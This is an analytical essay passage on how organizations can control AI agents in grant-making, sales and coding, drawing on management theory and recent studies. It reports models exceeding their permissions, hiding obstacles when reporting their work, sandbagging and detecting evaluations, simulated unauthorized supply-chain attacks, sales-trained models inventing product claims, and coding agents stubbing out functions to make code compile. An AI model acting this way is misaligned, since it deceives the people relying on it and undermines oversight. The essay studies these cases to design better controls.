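Stable membership is the hardest part of a clan to reproduce. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, 75 days later. Ouchi thought clans needed stable membership because people acquire values more slowly than skills. A developer can train a new model before anyone uses it, so the model doesn't need years in the job to learn. But the charity's staff still need time to find out how far they can trust it.

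### The case for relying on trained values

Employers can't verify people's values either. A hospital trusts a new doctor largely because of her training, and it can't check whether she is kind to patients when nobody is watching. A developer can examine a model far more thoroughly. It can put the model in the same situation a thousand times, change one detail and run it again, and include emergencies that a doctor might meet once in her career.

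Training also removes some of the usual drawbacks of clan control. Eisenhardt thought the main disadvantage of employing people who share the organization's preferences was that this takes a long time to set up. A charity that buys a trained model doesn't have to wait, and it can run twenty copies without socializing each one. The values can also survive when the model is replaced, because the developer can train the next one on the same document, as a medical school can teach the same ethics to each new class.

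Written values may also help in situations that nobody foresaw, where the charity most needs them. An agent that understands why the charity wants to reach poor neighborhoods might notice that a polished application came from a wealthy school with a professional fundraiser. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it expects that explaining its reasons will make good values more likely. This is plausible, but Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document.

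### The case against

Developers can test a model's values only where somebody can judge its behavior. OpenAI's testers could see that GPT-6.1 Astra had exceeded its permissions because they knew what those permissions were. They could not have tested in the same way whether it would choose good youth projects. If such a test existed, the charity could use it and would not need clan control. The charity therefore has to assume that a model that behaves well when people can judge it will also behave well when they can't.

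There is some reason to doubt this assumption. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on evaluations, and others in which models detected that they were being evaluated. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's findings about its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as people intend. But it showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. These comparisons don't show how much OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved partly because of how that model reported its work.

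Job candidates also behave better when they know someone is assessing them. But few people can keep up a pretense through years of training and daily work with colleagues, so a clan learns a lot about its members. We can't assume that pretending is equally hard for a model.

Even honest testers may not test the situation that matters. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, reported the company's claim that no model in the world was more aligned. Later that month, Mint reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had found GPT-6 Astra more likely in simulations than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains. Both could be true, because a model can behave better than its rivals in most situations and worse in one. The charity has no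 way of knowing whether its grant decisions resemble the situations where the model behaves better or the one where it behaves worse.

Copies of a model also tend to share its faults. Suppose three people read each application, and each has a 10% chance of overlooking a serious problem. If their mistakes are independent, all three will overlook it only 0.1% of the time. Three copies of a model with the same blind spot could all overlook it 10% of the time. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* predicts that debate among agents will help little unless they draw on different models, tools or evidence. Copies also offer little of the variety in methods that Ouchi valued in clans.

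Learning from experience is hard because developers replace models often. If a developer released a new version every 75 days and the charity waited three years to judge its grants, about 14 newer versions would have appeared. The charity would also have to check whether the developer had trained each one on the same values. Anthropic says it wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026) for its mainline, general-access models, and that some of its specialized models don't fully fit it.

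An agent may also be worse at such work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that agents do well in programming because software can check their output and mistakes appear quickly, which also makes them easier to train. Agents struggle where only a qualified person can judge the output, or where there is no correct answer to compare it with. If the charity can't tell a good decision from a bad one, the developer probably couldn't either when it trained the model.

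The objections seem stronger when the stakes are high. An agent with good values is better than one without them in any job, but good values alone aren't enough reason for the charity to let it award the grants. The charity could reasonably rely on the agent's values for a task such as setting the tone of a thank-you letter, where a mistake does little harm and is easy to apologize for.

### Splitting the work, measuring it or leaving it to people

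The charity can also change the work so that it no longer has to rely on values alone. Eisenhardt describes several options, including designing simpler jobs, in which behavior is easy to observe, and buying better information about complex jobs.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a form of the first option that they call "contract-first decomposition". Under this approach, a manager delegates a task only if someone can verify its result precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to check, he splits the task into smaller ones, and he keeps splitting until each piece matches a check he has available. The charity could divide up its grant-making like this:

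| Task | Who does it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that applicants are eligible | Agent | Behavior control: software confirms that the agent looked up every applicant in the official register |
| Add up the proposed budgets | Agent | Output control: software repeats the sums |
| Summarize the applications | Agent | Output control: staff compare a random sample with the originals |
| Choose 20 projects | Staff | Clan control |

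The last task is hard to split further. An agent could score each project separately for need, cost and the experience of its leaders, and staff could check each score. But someone still has to decide how much each score counts, and nobody knows the right answer. A formula would make the choice look measurable and obscure the difficult part, which is setting the weights.

Splitting a task can also add mistakes. If a job has ten steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and any mistake spoils the result, the job comes out right only about 90% of the time. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* warns that agents lose context when they hand work to one another and treat summaries as authoritative. For example, one agent's summary might omit that a project's leader is about to resign, and the next agent might then praise the project's experienced leadership. The charity should split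 a task only if the benefit of the checks this allows outweighs the harm from the added mistakes.

Better measurement could eventually show whether the agent has good judgment. Suppose 30 applications are borderline and the charity has enough money left for ten of them. It could ask the agent to rank all 30, set the ranking aside and choose ten by lottery. A few years later, it could check whether the funded projects the agent had ranked higher did better than the others. Without the lottery, the charity would learn only about projects the agent liked. Ten projects are too few to prove much, so it would have to repeat this over several rounds, ideally with the same model. This is worthwhile only for a charity that expects to make many more grants.

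Until then, the charity should leave the final choice to people. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the cost of careful monitoring can make a person cheaper than an AI agent for high-consequence work in critical fields. The charity can't measure its staff's judgment any better than the agent's, but it has known its staff for years, they don't all think alike, and they can explain a bad decision to the donors. The staff should choose before they see any ranking by the agent, because otherwise they may just approve it.

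## Sales

Sales seem well suited to output control. A shop's software records each sale as it happens, at almost no cost, and nobody disputes the amount. Persuasion is much harder to reduce to rules, just as Ouchi could not say what made his boutique's buyer successful. Consistent with this, the shops Eisenhardt studied tended to pay commission where selling involved a lot of personal service.

Revenue doesn't measure whether the agent told the truth, whether the product suited the customer, or whether the customer will come back. Holmstrom and Milgrom's work suggests that an agent rewarded for revenue may neglect all three. Revenue also takes time to settle, because some customers cancel. Some customers would have bought without talking to the agent, so a manager who credits the agent with every sale will overrate it.

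### Counting the sales that last

Suppose two agents sell the same subscription. The company earns $50 on each subscription the customer keeps and loses $40 on each one the customer cancels.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 120 | 100 |
| Cancellations | 30 | 4 |
| Earned on kept sales | 90 × $50 = $4,500 | 96 × $50 = $4,800 |
| Lost on cancellations | 30 × $40 = $1,200 | 4 × $40 = $160 |
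| Profit | $3,300 | $4,640 |

A manager who counts sales will prefer agent A, which sold 20% more than agent B, although agent B earned the company 41% more. Each cancellation reduces the company's earnings by $90, because the company loses $40 instead of earning $50. Agent A would have earned the company more than agent B if no more than 15 of agent A's customers had cancelled.

The manager should also wait until most of the cancellations have come in before comparing the agents. If only ten of agent A's customers and one of agent B's cancel in the first week, agent A still appears to lead, by $5,100 to $4,910.

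This is still output control, with a better measure. The measure would not detect a customer who keeps a disappointing product and never buys from the company again, or one who never learns that the agent misled her.

### What research on salespeople found

In 1987, Erin Anderson and Richard Oliver divided sales management into outcome-based and behavior-based systems, which correspond to output control and behavior control. Avila and Tadepalli (1999) explain that a salesperson judged by results will concentrate on quick sales, because he may change jobs before a slower strategy produces results. A manager who looks at behavior can balance this month's sales against a long relationship with the customer. Avila and Tadepalli therefore argue that behavior control fits better with customer orientation, meaning attention to the customer's needs.

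Oliver and Anderson tested the theory in *An Empirical Test of the Consequences of Behavior- and Outcome-Based Sales Control Systems* (1994) by studying how sales representatives' perceptions of the control system influenced them, using a diverse sample. Their next paper, *Behavior- and Outcome-Based Sales Control Systems* (1995), summarizes the result as effects on salespeople's feelings and thinking. Neither effect shows whether customers bought more suitable products, and neither has an obvious counterpart in an AI agent.

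The evidence on results slightly favors behavior control. Sihag and Rijsdijk combined sales studies and found that behavior control had a somewhat stronger link with performance. *Examining the consequences of sales management control strategies* reports that earlier findings in favor of behavior control held up in Austrian and British companies. In *Salesforce Control Systems as Direct Antecedents of Salesperson and Sales Unit Performance*, Benet-Zepf, Marin-Garcia and Küster (2017) reviewed research from 1983 to 2014 and concluded that good selling behavior comes before good results. If so, a manager who watches behavior may notice a problem before it affects the sales figures. But *30 years later*, another review, cites research suggesting that no single system is best for every firm.

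Practical limits also influence which controls managers use. *An empirical investigation of the antecedents of salesforce control systems* tested 11 hypotheses, some of them from Ouchi's theory, on 270 German sales organizations. The data supported many of them, but larger salesforces used less behavior control, the opposite of the prediction. One possible reason is that managers can't sit in on every sales call. That limit is weaker for an agent that sells by chat, because the company has a full transcript and can search it with software.

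Agents have no careers to protect, but the worry about quick sales may still apply to them if a manager replaces the lowest seller each month.

### Training a model to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train language models on customers' choices. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and descriptions of 1,024 electronic products from Amazon. Each model wrote two sales pitches for each product. Twenty simulated customers with different personalities, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, then said which pitch they preferred and why.

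El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In "rejection fine-tuning", the model learned from the pitch that most customers preferred. In "text feedback", it also learned to predict what the customers thought of both pitches. They then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 other products, and used GPT-4o to look for pitches that misrepresented the product.

| Model and training | Customers who chose the trained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
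|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

In one example, the original model advertised a case for a Garmin watch without naming its material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials". After text feedback, it described the case as soft and flexible silicone, which was not in the product description. These false claims appeared even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful.

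El and Zou summarize the sales experiment as a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied by a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. One version gained 6.3 percentage points in sales with a 5.7% rise in misleading pitches, and the other gained 5.9 points with a 14.0% rise. Nobody bought anything in the experiment, so "sales" here means a preference between two pitches.

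The increases in misleading pitches are small in absolute terms. Llama's 14.0% rise amounts to about three extra misleading pitches out of 1,024, and Qwen's largest rise to about five. Any one of these increases could be due to chance. But misleading pitches increased in all four cases, and did so again when the researchers described the simulated customers by age, income and other demographic facts instead of by personality.

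It is less clear that the false claims won the customers. Qwen had the largest relative increase in misleading pitches but gained almost no customers in the main experiment. The results suggest that training on customers' choices can increase false claims, whether or not those claims help sales.

The gain in persuasion carried over to human participants, who preferred the description by Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). A company could produce a similar effect without training a model, by trying ten sales scripts and keeping the one that sells best. If that script falsely claims the product is made of silicone, the company may not notice unless somebody checks the script against the product.

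### Agents with real customers

Field studies can measure more than persuasion, because real customers can return a product that turns out not to be silicone. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied a chatbot that an international online retailer introduced in 2023. The retailer randomly divided 44,614 customers who had asked a question before buying. Two-thirds could talk to the chatbot, and the rest received an automatic message saying that no customer service was available.

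Customers with the chatbot spent 16.3% more on average. About 7.3% of them bought something, compared with 6.0% of the others, and the average buyer spent about the same in both groups. Fang and colleagues tracked returns for a year and found no significant change. The share of ratings with four or five stars rose by 4.5%, though the evidence for this was weak.

This is encouraging, but only 3,076 customers bought anything, so the study could have missed a modest increase in returns. The retailer withheld the transcripts to protect customers' privacy, so the researchers could not count false statements. One of the researchers worked for the retailer and two consulted for it.

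*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a much larger trial that did examine what the agents said, although Tannenbaum's company, which makes and sells Javo, one of the sales agents tested, ran it. Over five months, the trial randomly divided 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites into groups. Some saw no agent, some could chat with Javo, and others could chat with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. At 20 of the sites, some visitors could chat with human staff. Among other outcomes, the trial measured revenue per visitor, which was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent.

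| | Javo | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Orders returned | 4.0% | 4.1% with no agent |
| Bookings cancelled | 11.9% | 12.2% with no agent |
| Complaints per 1,000 visitors | 0.18 | 0.20 with no agent |
| Audited messages with an unsupported claim | 0.15% | 0.56% with GPT-5.2 |
| Unauthorized offers | 0 | 3 with GPT-5.2 |

Javo had about 452,000 conversations. If it sent four messages in each, about half the total in a typical conversation, even a rate of 0.15% amounts to roughly 2,700 unsupported claims. These claims did not show up in returns or complaints. Most were perhaps harmless, but a company that relied on those two figures would not know whether they were.

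Tannenbaum also tested a version of Javo trained without examples of the limits on what it may claim and offer. This version scored slightly higher with simulated customers (7.13 out of 10 compared with 7.01, a difference that could be due to chance). But it succeeded on only 58% of τ-bench's shop tasks, compared with 73% for the version trained with those examples. A manager who chose between them by their sales scores would have picked the one worse at following a shop's rules.

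These results need independent confirmation. Tannenbaum acknowledges that nobody outside the company reviewed the statistics and that many of the websites came through his own network. He subtracts refunds made up to October 30 from revenue but published in October 2026, so the figures may omit the last refunds. The results also imply that offering visitors the GPT-5.2 agent reduced revenue by about 6%, which is hard to believe. Revenue per visitor was 16.9% higher with Javo than with the GPT-5.2 agent, but only 10.0% higher than with no agent. None of the trial's planned comparisons directly tests the GPT-5.2 agent against no agent.

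### When the agent misinforms a customer

A false statement can produce a sale that looks good in the company's records. The best-known ruling on the subject is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death in November 2022 when the airline's chatbot suggested that he could apply for a bereavement fare afterward. According to Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, it told him he had 90 days to do so. He bought his tickets at the standard price and applied, but the airline refused because another page on its website said that bereavement fares were not retroactive.

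Air Canada admitted the chatbot's words were misleading but suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. It held that a customer could not be expected to know which part of the airline's website was accurate. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) puts the total with fees at 812.02.

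Moffatt won at a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, whose decisions do not bind courts elsewhere, but the tribunal's reasoning still matters for the choice of control. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* reports its finding that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". A company that looks only at sales would struggle to show such care, whereas one that checks what its agent tells customers would have at least some evidence of it.

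Forbidding the agent to make promises may not be enough either. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that a chatbot's statement can mislead a customer even if the chatbot has no power to change the terms of the contract.

### Dividing the salesperson's job

Managers have poor process knowledge of persuasion but good process knowledge of factual accuracy, so it is reasonable to control the two differently. For example, a manager who doesn't know how to sell a sofa can still tell that "it ships in three days" is false when the supplier needs six weeks.

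| Part of the job | Control |
|---|---|
| Choosing the greeting, the tone and which suitable product to show first | Output control: profit after cancellations, compared with similar customers who had no agent |
| Stating prices, discounts, stock, delivery dates and refund terms | Behavior control: software compares each statement with the company's records before the customer sees it |
| Describing what a product is made of or can do | Behavior control: software or staff compare the claims with the product description |
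| Deciding whether the product suits the customer | Both: staff read a sample of conversations and track returns |

The company should check the second and third kinds of statement even if sales are excellent. Where a bad recommendation could do serious harm, the company can also stop the agent from making recommendations. Tannenbaum did this on financial advisory websites, where the agents could explain services and book consultations but not recommend investments.

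Checking conversations need not cost much compared with employing salespeople. In Tannenbaum's trial, a conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with a human, and almost the same share led to a sale, booking or inquiry (11.26% and 11.20%). If reading a conversation costs as much as a human having one, a company could pay someone to read every tenth Javo conversation and still spend an average of only $0.40 per conversation.

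Under too much behavior control, agents follow the sales script perfectly without selling any better. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested a small OpenAI model on five invented shopping problems. When told to act as a sales representative, the model proposed a next step in all five cases, compared with two when it acted as a general assistant, but it clearly recommended the right product in only three cases either way. Five cases prove little, but they hint at how the problem arises, since a manager who scored the model on proposing next steps would have seen a great improvement even though its recommendations were no better.

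The harm from relying too much on results usually shows up later. Sales rise, and weeks later so do cancellations, refunds and requests to honor offers the company never made. Fewer customers may come back. Some mistakes never show up. Air Canada learned what its chatbot had told Moffatt because he applied for the refund. If he had forgotten to apply, the airline's records would have shown only two full-fare tickets.

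## Coding

A company can try out an agent's code before using it, which it can't do with a live sales conversation. Programmers write automated tests, small programs that run part of the software and compare what it does with what it should do. A computer can run thousands of them on every change at little cost, and two programmers won't disagree about whether a test passed.

Tests measure only part of the output, though. Suppose an agent adds discount codes to an online shop. A test can confirm that a 10% code takes $5 off a $50 order. It won't show that the agent copied the calculation into six files, all of which someone will have to update when the tax rules change. It also won't show that a customer can use a code twice by clicking quickly, unless whoever wrote the tests thought of that.

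| Quality of the code | How the company finds out | When |
|---|---|---|
| It does what the tests ask | Automated tests | Minutes |
| It fits the rest of the system | A reviewer reads it | Hours or days |
| It is easy to change | A reviewer guesses, and later programmers find out | Months or years |
| It resists attack | Specialists try to break it, or criminals do | At any time, or never |

The process of writing good code is also only partly understood. Programmers know many useful steps, such as reproducing a bug before trying to fix it, but no set of steps guarantees a good design. Observing the work is less of a problem, because an agent's trace can show which files it opened and which commands it ran. Coding partly meets the conditions for both output control and behavior control, so the right control depends on the task.

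### When tests and maintainers disagree

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, then writes a change without seeing the tests used to grade it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes by five AI models. METR did not tell them which changes came from AI.

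The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years ago, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the scores from the tests. METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

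Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted its work hardly more often, because much of the code that now passed was badly written. A manager who looked only at the test results would have seen a clear improvement.

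The maintainers are an imperfect measure too, since they rejected about a third of the human-written changes their own projects had already accepted. Because the sample had only 47 of these changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after feedback. METR tested nothing newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The study therefore supports the claim that tests and maintainers measure different things more strongly than the claim that today's agents write poor code.

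Tests may miss more when a change is large. In an earlier check, METR (2025) reviewed 15 agent-written changes, found none ready to merge, and estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix each one. The human solutions to those problems averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. But the earlier check used only one model and METR's own reviewers, so size may not be the only reason the results differ.

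### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of them.

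In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a model could solve the problem and still fail. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked two other faults that the original programmer had fixed at the same time. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

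The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were among the hardest in the benchmark. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. METR had found a much lower error rate when maintainers reviewed some changes that had failed the tests. The tests had wrongly rejected a change for only one of 27 problems. The two results are compatible, because an unfair test can still reject a bad change. METR's sample was also small and not random.

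OpenAI also found that every model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems, which means the model had seen those problems in training. A pass that relies on such memory is no better evidence of skill than one earned by cheating. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning showed that it remembered a detail from the project's release notes that the description had left out.

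OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI later audited the benchmark and found serious problems in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

For a company using its own tests, wrongly rejecting a good change is usually less harmful than accepting a bad one. Someone will notice the rejection and may spend an hour finding out that the test was at fault, but nobody has a reason to look at a bad change that passes.

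### A port in 11 days

Good tests can still provide most of the control when the task suits them. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript and TypeScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used AI agents to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. The work took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak. Sumner puts the cost at around $165,000 and thinks the job would have taken three engineers about a year.

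Sumner used Bun's existing tests to decide when to accept the new version. He merged it once all of them passed on all six platforms he tested, after confirming that they were really running. On one platform, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. The agents had not skipped or deleted any tests. Bun's team had written the tests in TypeScript instead of Zig, so the same tests could be used on the Rust version. Willison (2026) considers this crucial to the port's success.

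A port suits output control unusually well because everybody agrees that the program should do what it did before. Bun's team had also written its tests for the old version, so the tests did not depend on how the agents understood the job.

Even so, when Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile (translate into a runnable program without errors), they replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He changed the instructions and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

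Sumner therefore also used a good deal of behavior control. The agents followed a written guide to translating Zig into Rust, and at least two reviewing agents checked each piece of work. One reviewer found code that compiled but would have released the same memory twice, which can crash a program. Sumner also read much of the code himself. The port doesn't show how well the tests would have worked without these controls.

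The tests missed some faults. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version but not in the new one. In one, the agents put a necessary step inside a check that Rust leaves out of released programs, so the feature worked for developers but failed for users. In another, a placeholder number that nobody replaced cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some projects needed.

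Nineteen regressions is a small number for such a large change, and the team has fixed them all. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. But Sumner can count only the regressions that people have found. He also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used, so a count by someone outside the company would be stronger evidence.

### Twice as many changes

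Most programming adds to a system instead of translating it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

| | Earlier | Later |
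|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that merged | 91% | 85% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment in a review | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have raised their output by splitting work into smaller pieces. The researchers' cautious estimate is that AI use itself multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46, since the 2.09 figure also includes company-wide trends.

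He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. The share that reverted (undid) earlier work fell slightly. The merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are as well as on how good the code is, so a manager cannot infer from a flat rate that quality held up. If reviewers accepted every good change but became worse at catching bad ones, for example, the rate could stay flat while quality fell.

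| Per 100 changes submitted | Careful reviewers | Overloaded reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad changes | 10 | 18 |
| Bad changes rejected | 9 (90%) | 9 (50%) |
| Changes merged | 91 | 91 |
| Bad changes merged | 1 | 9 |

The merge rate is 91% in both cases, but the overloaded reviewers let through nine times as many bad changes. Each of the company's reviewers handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The total number of pull requests had roughly tripled, while the share without human review rose from 11% to 32%. If both increases are measured from about the same date, the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

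Reverts depend less on the reviewers, but somebody has to notice a fault and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. Poor design rarely leads to a revert, because the code works and the next programmer just takes longer to change it. Bug fixes per developer also rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

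The company's record contains some reassuring evidence. Authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the next two weeks than with a new feature. Among similar changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones received slightly more human comments than others. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they can't rule out slower harm. We also don't know how many faults the AI reviewers caught that a human would have missed.

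Light review is common elsewhere. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged open-source changes people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines, even on changes with no sign of AI use. A merge is weak evidence of code quality when nobody reads the code.

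### From code to users

A manager can also measure something closer to the outcome than the number of merged changes. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. It matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

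| Measure | Level compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The effect shrinks as the measure gets closer to something a user can install. Demirer and colleagues explain this by people's limited capacity to review code and prepare releases. They estimate that the "elasticity of substitution" between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. Values below 1 mean that more of one input is of limited use without more of the other. If the two inputs matter equally, a simplified, single-stage version of their model is

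output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where an elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent of −3. With human effort fixed at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, and no amount of code can raise it by more than that. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show why a company might be tempted to remove human review. If review is the bottleneck, dropping it will raise the number of releases whether or not the reviews were useful.

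Releases are also an imperfect measure, since each one may now contain more improvements than before. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had generally increased, but total use of new apps in the three months after release had not. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The study also leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use, so a manager of such a system would need to find out whether employees use what the agents build.

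### Control where changes become lasting

Some people who use coding agents couldn't review the code even if they had time. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, interviewed a woman with no formal training in software who had used agents to build a system for a healthcare practice. The system handled scheduling and payroll and helped with note-taking. Since she lacked the process knowledge to judge the code, she controlled the points at which the agents' work would have lasting effects.

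She approved the agents' approach before they wrote anything, then tested the result on a private copy of the system. Nothing reached the live system without her approval, and the agents had no access to the live data. They could propose lessons for the rulebook they read at the start of every session, but she decided which to keep.

This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved properly. She couldn't see whether a backup was usable, so she relied on monitoring software and reviewer agents, and several of these checks misled her. Some backup monitors confirmed only that intermediate steps had happened, not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure.

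Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result. If ten of a system's 100 checks stopped running and five others failed, such a report would show a pass rate of 94% (85 of 90), although only 85% of all the checks had passed. In the worst incident, a monitor misclassified long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

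The operator learned to check the tests by recreating a known fault and confirming that the relevant test failed. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she said. Likewise, restoring a backup to a spare computer would be better evidence that it works than a message that the backup ran. The automated repair needed to be replaced with a monitor that can only raise an alarm, which does much less damage when it is wrong.

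Ferris and Bonilla compared the checks she had built up with 84 items from public security standards, and the checks covered 69 of them. They point out that this doesn't show the system was secure. The study also covers a single case, with no comparison. The agents that routinely reviewed the code came from the same family of models as the one that wrote it, so they may have had the same blind spots.

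### Ports, new features and security

The table suggests how a company might control different kinds of coding.

| Task | Main control | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Port with thorough tests | Output control: the existing tests, which the agents may not change | Confirm that every test ran, look for empty stand-ins and release the new version gradually |
| New feature | Output control for what the feature does, behavior control for how it fits the system | Approve the plan, check the tests and read the code that other parts will depend on |
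| Security-critical change | Behavior control, with tests as an extra check | Limit what the agent can reach, read the whole change and approve its release |

A port belongs in the first row only if its tests are thorough, and having many tests doesn't guarantee that. If the tests are poor, a company can run the old and new versions on the same real inputs and investigate any differences. This won't catch faults carried over from the old version, but a port isn't supposed to fix those.

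A new feature has no old version to compare against, so someone must write new tests. If the agent that writes the code also writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both. Ferris and Bonilla cite research showing that models write less accurate tests when they have seen faulty code. A person who knows what users want should therefore choose the examples that the tests check.

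People don't need to review every new feature with equal care. If an agent builds a page for next week's office party, passing the tests is enough, because the company will soon delete the page. If an agent is going to change how the company stores customer addresses, someone should read the design before it starts, because other programmers will build on that decision for years. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and keeping track of the code that humans no longer read.

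Output control is weakest for security. Tests usually show that software handles the situations its programmers expected, while an attacker looks for ones they didn't. A system with no known break-ins may be secure, or it may have been broken into without anyone noticing. After Bun passed its full set of tests, Sumner's team still did 11 rounds of security review. The team also ran the parts of Bun that read files on 100 billion automatically generated inputs, which led to around 15 more fixes. A serious breach can cost so much that, under the break-even rule, it is worth having an expert read the code even if this delays the release.

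Process knowledge is better for coding than for design, because security specialists have published long lists of common weaknesses. Software can enforce some of the rules for avoiding them. In ordinary Rust code, for example, the compiler rejects a program that uses memory after releasing it, whatever the program is for. This behavior control takes none of a reviewer's time, and it was Sumner's main reason for choosing Rust over a style guide, which reviewers would have had to enforce. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't guarantee this protection, so a reviewer with only a few hours should probably start there.

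## Research

Ouchi thought that a research laboratory could use neither output control nor behavior control. If he was right, a company whose AI agents do research can rely only on the agents' trained values, which are a weak basis for important decisions. But drug companies seem to use both controls with some success, and a computer can now check some of the agents' research.

### Control in drug laboratories

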